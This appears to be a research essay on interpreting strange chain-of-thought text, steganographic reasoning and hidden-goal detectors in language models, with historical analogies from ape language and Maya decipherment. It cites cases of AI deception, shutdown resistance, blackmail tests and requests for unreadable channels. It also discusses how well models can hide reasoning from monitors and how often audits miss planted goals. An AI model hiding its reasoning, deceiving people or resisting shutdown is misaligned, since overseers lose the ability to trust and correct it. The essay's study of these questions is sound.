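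### Odd text as a by-product of training

Strange text may contain reasoning, but the main competing explanation is that training produced it by accident. When developers reward a model for correct answers, they also reinforce whatever it wrote before those answers. A useless phrase can persist just because it often came before a correct answer.

In one transcript discussed in *the unintelligibility is ours*, a model repeated the same 14-word phrase 14 times, which would be a very inefficient way to calculate anything. A contributor who helped study o3 says that repetitive strings like "disclaim disclaim" came almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after the training that made o3 more capable. The odd words were also more common when o3 answered science questions than when researchers tested it for scheming. If they were mainly a code for plotting, one would expect them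 to be more common in the scheming tests.

Others point out that developers often penalise long chains of thought, which creates an incentive for a useful shorthand. Evidence from GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, fits both explanations. About 0.55% of the tokens in its reasoning were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, so a translator could read them, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

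The contributors disagree most about what other companies' models show. Some of those models are more capable than o3 and write much more normal prose, so one side concludes that powerful reasoning doesn't require strange language. The other side replies that developers may have trained those models to write readable reasoning, in which case the models' prose shows little about what would happen without that training. Outsiders can't settle this while the companies keep most details of their training private.

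I think the by-product explanation is the best one for the repeated words. It is weaker for the card puzzle, where the symbols seem to match cards and moves. It also explains only where a word came from. A word that enters a model's vocabulary by accident can still acquire a use, so researchers would have to test the word's effect separately. For example, they could delete "disclaim" wherever it occurs and compare the results with what happens when they delete the same number of ordinary words.

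Experiments on smaller models show that the content of written working sometimes matters little to whether the answer is correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models that learned school maths from examples in which the working belonged to an unrelated problem. They still answered 82% of problems like those in their training correctly, but never produced valid working. Valmeekam et al. (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, found that reinforcement learning made a model's answers more accurate without making its working any more valid. The computer scientist William Merrill told Quanta Magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

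But these results don't show that the models weren't reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* points out that a model could have reasoned usefully internally while writing invalid steps. The results also may not apply to the largest models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model did badly at maths with an empty chain of thought and well with the paraphrased one, so it seems to have needed readable content.

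### Reasoning inside innocent text

The best evidence on steganographic reasoning comes from Schulz and colleagues, who tried to get models to do it. On the shell game, none of the eight leading models they prompted did better with hidden reasoning than with no written reasoning at all. Models learned to hide a message much more easily than to hide reasoning. When models learned to do both from examples, hidden reasoning took between 2.4 and 20 times as much training. The exception was a cover task that made hiding information unusually convenient, on which one prompted model, GPT-5.5, solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it wrote nothing.

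They compared concealed working with no text, not with filler. The lack of a filler control matters little for the failures, because text that helps no more than having no text gives no sign of containing reasoning. A filler control would have made GPT-5.5's success more convincing, but its gain of 46 points is far larger than the 13 points that Baherwani and colleagues got from filler at best. Schulz and colleagues also altered a value in the concealed working of models that had learned to conceal it. Past the first few steps, none of the models got back to the correct value, and most carried the error forward. They consider this good evidence that the models were reasoning through the text, but not conclusive, because altered text is unlike anything the models had learned from.

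The researchers suspect that steganographic reasoning is hard because, for each new piece of text, the model must recover the last hidden result, work out the next one, conceal it, and continue the innocent text, all at once. If they are right, a more capable model might manage it. They could afford to train only small and mid-sized models and tested the most capable ones by prompting alone, so the failures are weaker evidence of what those models could learn. On the other hand, the hidden problems were much simpler than a plan to deceive a developer would be, which makes the failures more reassuring.

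Someone who claims to have found a second line of reasoning inside an ordinary chain of thought is crediting the model with an ability that models seldom show even when researchers ask for it. A few suggestive phrases aren't enough evidence, especially if the text is shorter than the unicity distance for the proposed code. If the visible reasoning doesn't account for the answer, the model is far more likely to have left something out than to have encoded it. In *Lie to Me*, even the model with the highest rate of acknowledging hints failed to mention them about one time in ten.

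## The costs of reading too little and too much

A few suggestive phrases may justify investigating whether a model is reasoning in secret, but they don't show that it is. Investigating a harmless model wastes a few days, while telling the public that it has a secret plan could ruin a product and frighten people for nothing. A public announcement therefore needs much better evidence than an investigation.

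### When to act on an uncertain reading

Let *p* be the probability that a model has a certain belief or goal. If people act on the ascription and the model doesn't have it, they pay the cost of over-reading, C_over. If they do nothing and the model does have it, they pay the cost of under-reading, C_under. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) · C_over and doing nothing costs *p* · C_under. Acting is therefore cheaper when

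*p* · C_under > (1 − *p*) · C_over,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

Suppose that 1% of a company's models have a hidden goal, and that its detector catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the others. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal, and the detector flags 60 of them. It also flags 396 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged model has a hidden goal is therefore 60/456, or about 13%. It is this low because harmless models are 99 times as common as models with a hidden goal, so even a 4% error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

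Suppose the company has a second detector that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first one's. Among the models the first detector flagged, the second also flags 36 of the 60 with hidden goals and about 16 of the 396 harmless ones. A model that both detectors flag therefore has a 36/52, or about 69%, probability of having a hidden goal.

With a threshold of 5%, one alarm is enough to justify an investigation. Investigating after one alarm also leads to less total harm, if each investigation settles the matter and we count a miss as 20 times as harmful as a false alarm.

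| Which models to investigate | Harmless models investigated | Hidden goals missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Those with at least one alarm from the first detector | 396 | 40 | 1,196 |
| Those with alarms from both | 16 | 64 | 1,296 |
| All | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |

Waiting for the second alarm avoids 380 unnecessary investigations but misses another 24 hidden goals. Someone who thinks a miss is more than about 240 times as bad as a false alarm should investigate every model, whether or not the first detector flags it, which makes the detector useless.

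One alarm doesn't justify announcing what the model's goal is. If a false announcement does four times as much harm as keeping quiet about a real goal, an announcement is justified only when it is at least 80% likely to be true, and even two alarms don't make it that likely. The detector also indicates only that some hidden goal exists. If the investigators' best guess about its content is right half the time when a hidden goal exists, that guess is about 35% likely to be true after two alarms.

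Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. They consider the argument that scheming could be so catastrophic that researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of it. They reply that adjusting the assessment of evidence to suit the stakes invites groupthink and confirmation bias. The threshold rule lets us accept this reply and still act early, because the stakes change the threshold but not *p*. They also worry that weak claims discredit the whole field, which is a reason to set C_over higher.

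### Alarms that share a mistake

The 69% figure depends on the second detector wrongly flagging only 4% of the harmless models that the first one flagged. But if both detectors react to models trained on a lot of fiction about deceitful robots, the second might flag half of those 396 models, or 198. The probability after two alarms would then be 36/234, or about 15%, so the second alarm would have added little to the first.

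Two tools can easily share an error. For example, the verbalizer and the Jacobian lens could both indicate that a model suspects a test when it only registers that something seems artificial. Researchers can measure the overlap by running both tools on models known to be harmless and counting how often both are wrong about the same ones. They can also look for a different kind of evidence, such as how the model behaves when it could advance its supposed goal.

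Agreement among people can mislead in the same way. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams reported that apes could learn human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Francine Patterson's gorilla Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. But Summerfield and colleagues explain that the researchers relied on anecdotes and their own interpretations, without working out how often an apt combination would occur by chance. "Water bird" sounds like a new name for a swan, but Washoe might have been signing about the water and then about the bird.

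Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and the recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, with little or no grammar. A simpler explanation was that Nim kept signing until the food arrived. Terrace published the negative results in 1979, and funding for the field collapsed.

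Summerfield and colleagues see similar prompting in a well-known story about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to get them to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest giving models conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, as a control for experiments in which a model wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down. If the model wavers just as much over dessert, the shutdown result is poor evidence that it wants to survive. Their criticism applies less to experiments such as the altered blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5, which compared the same model with and without one change.

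### Chatbots that stopped using English

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained chatbots at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). They let only one of the two bots learn from each negotiation, because updating both "led to divergence from human language". In some early experiments the bots had produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Newspapers, including The Independent in *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017), reported that Facebook had shut down bots that had invented their own language. The Independent later amended its article to stress that the researchers had stopped because the bots weren't doing the job, not out of fear.

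The coverage was roughly right that the bots had a language. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, told Snopes that they had "a simple language" in some sense, which arose because the researchers had rewarded them for good deals and not for good English. Dhruv Batra, another researcher, compared it to saying "the" five times to ask for five of something. Researchers could test that reading by adding a repetition and checking whether the other bot hands over one more item. The coverage was wrong to add a motive, because a code that people can't follow may not be meant to hide anything from them.

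The same paper reports a more troubling result from bots that wrote readable English. They sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could "compromise" later by giving it up. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had learned to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues would reserve that word for an agent that misleads another while privately representing the truth. The bots did receive the true value of each item as an input. But to show that a bot was trying to create a false belief, researchers would also need evidence that it represented what its partner believed, because a reward for good deals could reinforce the trick even in a bot that had no such representation.

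A similar scare followed in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to ask for encrypted channels that people couldn't read. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a researcher traced the three most popular screenshots. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Batra pointed out that the agents' training text would have included coverage of the 2017 experiment. The earlier over-reading may therefore have taught models that bots ask for secret languages, and so helped produce the evidence for the later one.

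### Birds eating bugs

Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, made an easier claim to check, about an image generator. They asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The subtitles were gibberish, but when the researchers used the words "Apoploe vesrreaitais" as a new prompt, the program drew birds. A longer phrase seemed to mean bugs, and combining the two phrases sometimes produced pictures of birds eating bugs. They reported that the bug phrase worked only about half the time and that reliable phrases were hard to find.

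The analyst Benjamin Hilton then tried the phrases in other prompts. The Independent reports that when he added "3d render" to the bug phrase, the program drew things from the sea. Hilton thought most of the supposed vocabulary looked like random noise, but agreed that the claim about the bird phrase had some merit.

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offers a possible explanation. The software splits unfamiliar words into pieces, and "Apoploe" may share its opening pieces with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. If so, the program was responding to fragments of existing words, and calling this a "hidden vocabulary" is misleading. Researchers could test this with new nonsense words that keep those pieces and change the rest.

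With an image generator, anyone can test a proposed translation in a hundred new sentences the same afternoon, which nobody can do with a reading of the Phaistos disc.

### Writing that scholars took for pictures

Scholars read too little into the Maya script of Central America. According to the Long Now Foundation, people long viewed the glyphs as cartoonish pictures of universal ideas. Until the second half of the twentieth century, most specialists denied that the glyphs recorded sounds, and concentrated on numbers and dates, according to UNC Libraries. Ignace Gelb, a leading historian of writing, didn't count the glyphs as true writing, according to Wikipedia's *Ignace Gelb*.

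The sceptics had good reason to be careful. In the 1930s and 1940s, the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf published readings that treated Maya glyphs as phonetic. In *Whorf's Attempts to Decipher the Maya Hieroglyphs* (1950), J. Eric S. Thompson, the leading Maya scholar of the time, showed that Whorf had derived the name of one month in two incompatible ways and had misidentified four of the five signs he relied on in a passage about weaving. With such a loose method, Thompson wrote, "one can get almost any interpretation one likes".

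Thompson said he was attacking Whorf's reasoning, not Whorf's conclusion about the nature of the script. The distinction was wise because the conclusion was partly right. In 1952 the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov argued that a supposed Maya alphabet, which the Spanish priest Diego de Landa had recorded in the sixteenth century, was really a list of syllables. UNC Libraries' *Yuri V. Knorozov (1922–1999)* blames Thompson's opposition and Cold War suspicion for the slow acceptance of this argument. A scholar who has refuted several bad arguments for a conclusion may stop expecting a good one, even though the bad arguments are no evidence that the conclusion is false.

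Tatiana Proskouriakoff corrected another part of the mistake without working out how any of the glyphs sounded. In *Historical Implications of a Pattern of Dates at Piedras Negras, Guatemala* (1960), she showed that the carved monuments at one Maya city fall into separate groups, each with its own set of dates. She later described her reasoning in an article published by the Penn Museum. Each group began with a carving of a figure seated in a niche, which she first took to be connected with human sacrifice. But each set of dates also included an event from 12 to 31 years before the one marked by the first monument, and later monuments celebrated the anniversaries of that earlier event. An event that nobody records at the time but that people celebrate decades later could well be the birth of a future ruler. The niche scene would then show the ruler taking power.

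She tested this idea in several ways:

- The three sets whose full length she knew covered 60, 64 and 56 years, which are plausible lifetimes.
- In each set, the same name glyph followed both the birth date and the date of taking power, and each set had a different name.
- Two monuments showed a robed figure that many scholars had taken for a male priest, but the name beside it began with a woman's face. A third monument showed a small figure next to her, along with a second birth date only three years before the latest date on the stone.

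The small figure was evidently her daughter. Like the handles on the tripod tablet, the child in the carving provided a check that didn't depend on how anyone read the words. The obituary *Tatiana Proskouriakoff* credits the 1960 paper with ending a long stagnation in the field.

Proskouriakoff thought that scholars had missed the history in Maya texts because they could already read the dates and astronomy. These took up so much of the texts that there seemed to be no room for anything else. Researchers who can detect the topics in a model's activations could make the same mistake and overlook its goals.

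### Translated thoughts and clean readouts

Anthropic announced its verbalizer in May 2026 under the title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld trace how news sites took up this wording. One site reported that the method translated the thoughts of AI models, and another that it exposed an AI's inner monologue. They point out that this language came from the announcement, not the technical paper. Anthropic did warn in the announcement that descriptions could be false, but most people who saw the headlines will not have read the announcement or the paper.

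A headline about a model's "true thoughts" implies that the description is accurate and that the model has thoughts in the sense that people do. The method doesn't establish either claim, because verbalizers often produce false descriptions, and even a perfectly accurate one wouldn't show that the model has thoughts in that sense. Šekrst and Geld also worry that readers will take a verbalizer's sentences about inner states as evidence of consciousness, even though it learned to produce such language in training.

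They also identify the opposite danger, that a regulator might treat the absence of any suspicious description as proof of innocence. That would be a mistake, because in Anthropic's own tests, automated auditors that had the verbalizer but no access to the data behind a planted goal found the goal in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors with other tools did worse, finding it less than 3% of the time.

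Suppose an audit finds a hidden goal 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the probability of a hidden goal was 30% beforehand, a clean result lowers it to

0.3 × 0.85 / (0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7) ≈ 27%.

Repeating the audit may not help much, because a tool that can't detect a certain kind of goal will miss it every time. A company that publishes a clean result should therefore also publish how often the same audit finds goals that researchers have planted.

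### Safety checks, blame and moral status

People who fear hidden goals have a strong case when the proposed action is a safety check. A check requires few resources and is reversible, while a capable system with a concealed plan could do enormous damage. Often the check doesn't depend on ascribing a belief to the system. Kahn notes that agents on Moltbook can use software tools, so an agent that merely imitates a plotter could still cause harm. But false alarms also do harm, which grows with their number. In the invented case, 396 of the 456 alarms are false, and investigators who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully.

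Blame requires more confidence, because it usually depends on what someone knew or intended. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the probability of guilt must be at least 10/11, or about 91%, to justify convicting. Even two independent alarms don't reach that threshold. Wrongly blaming a machine can also let the people responsible avoid blame. If a taxi company rewards its agent for high fares and then blames the agent's greed for overcharging, passengers may never ask who chose the reward. Holding the company responsible doesn't require any view about what the agent believes.

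Moral status, meaning whether a system's interests matter for its own sake, is the hardest case for the rule. Under-reading could mean mistreating vast numbers of beings, since a company can run millions of copies of one model. Over-reading could mean sacrificing human interests for systems that have none, and encouraging lonely people to devote themselves to a chatbot. Some reasonable people think under-reading is a hundred or more times worse than over-reading, and others think the reverse, so the threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

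It is also unclear how to estimate *p*. Researchers can plant hidden goals in a model and measure how often a detector finds them. Many people think that moral status depends on consciousness, but no model is known to be conscious, or known not to be, so researchers have nothing on which to test a consciousness detector. We therefore can't calculate how much, if at all, a verbalizer's sentence about suffering should raise the probability.

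But the rule applies to each action separately, so people don't need to settle whether models have moral status before acting. Keeping a copy of a retired model costs little and might be justified even if the probability that it has moral status is only 1%. Giving models legal rights that compete with people's rights would require a much higher probability. Those who fear under-reading can fairly ask for the cheap precautions now, and people worried about over-reading can fairly insist that taking them doesn't concede that the models are conscious.

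### Words for each level of evidence

Much over-reading comes from using "believes" for every kind of result. Researchers and journalists could instead use four expressions, each requiring more evidence than the last. The table applies them to the taxi agent and the code "B7" in its log.

| Wording | Evidence needed | The taxi agent |
|---|---|---|
| It **tracks** a fact | A state or word varies with the fact in cases that played no part in the reading | "B7" appears on new trips when the short road is blocked, and rarely otherwise |
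| It **represents** the fact | Changing the state changes behaviour as the fact would, and controls rule out rival explanations | Adding "B7" to its memory sends it down the long road, while adding other codes doesn't |
| It **acts as if it believes** the fact | Its behaviour fits the belief in varied situations and changes with the evidence | It warns a cyclist about the blockage, and takes the short road after seeing footage of it open |
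| It **believes** the fact | All of the above, with tests that rule out role play and mere acceptance, and a stated view of what belief is | It gives the same answer in another character and when the stakes change |

Someone who holds the behavioural view may see little difference between the last two wordings, and someone who thinks belief requires consciousness may never use "believes" for a machine.

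Judging by the pictures, the bird phrase tracked birds. If Batra was right, the Facebook bots' repeated words at least tracked quantities. Anthropic wrote that, according to its verbalizer, Claude was aware it was being evaluated in 26% of the problems in a popular coding test. "Tracks" would be safer than "aware" there too, because the verbalizer may have picked up the format of the problems.

How far up the scale researchers need to go depends on how they will use the claim. Šekrst and Geld accept untested claims as a guide to where to look next if they are clearly labelled, but in an audit they want claims about a state's function to pass an intervention test before being recorded.

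Even a carefully worded claim should include a probability, since "may have a hidden goal" could mean 1% or 70%. After one alarm in the invented case, the company should write that there is about a 13% chance that the model has a hidden goal, and that nobody yet knows what the goal would be.
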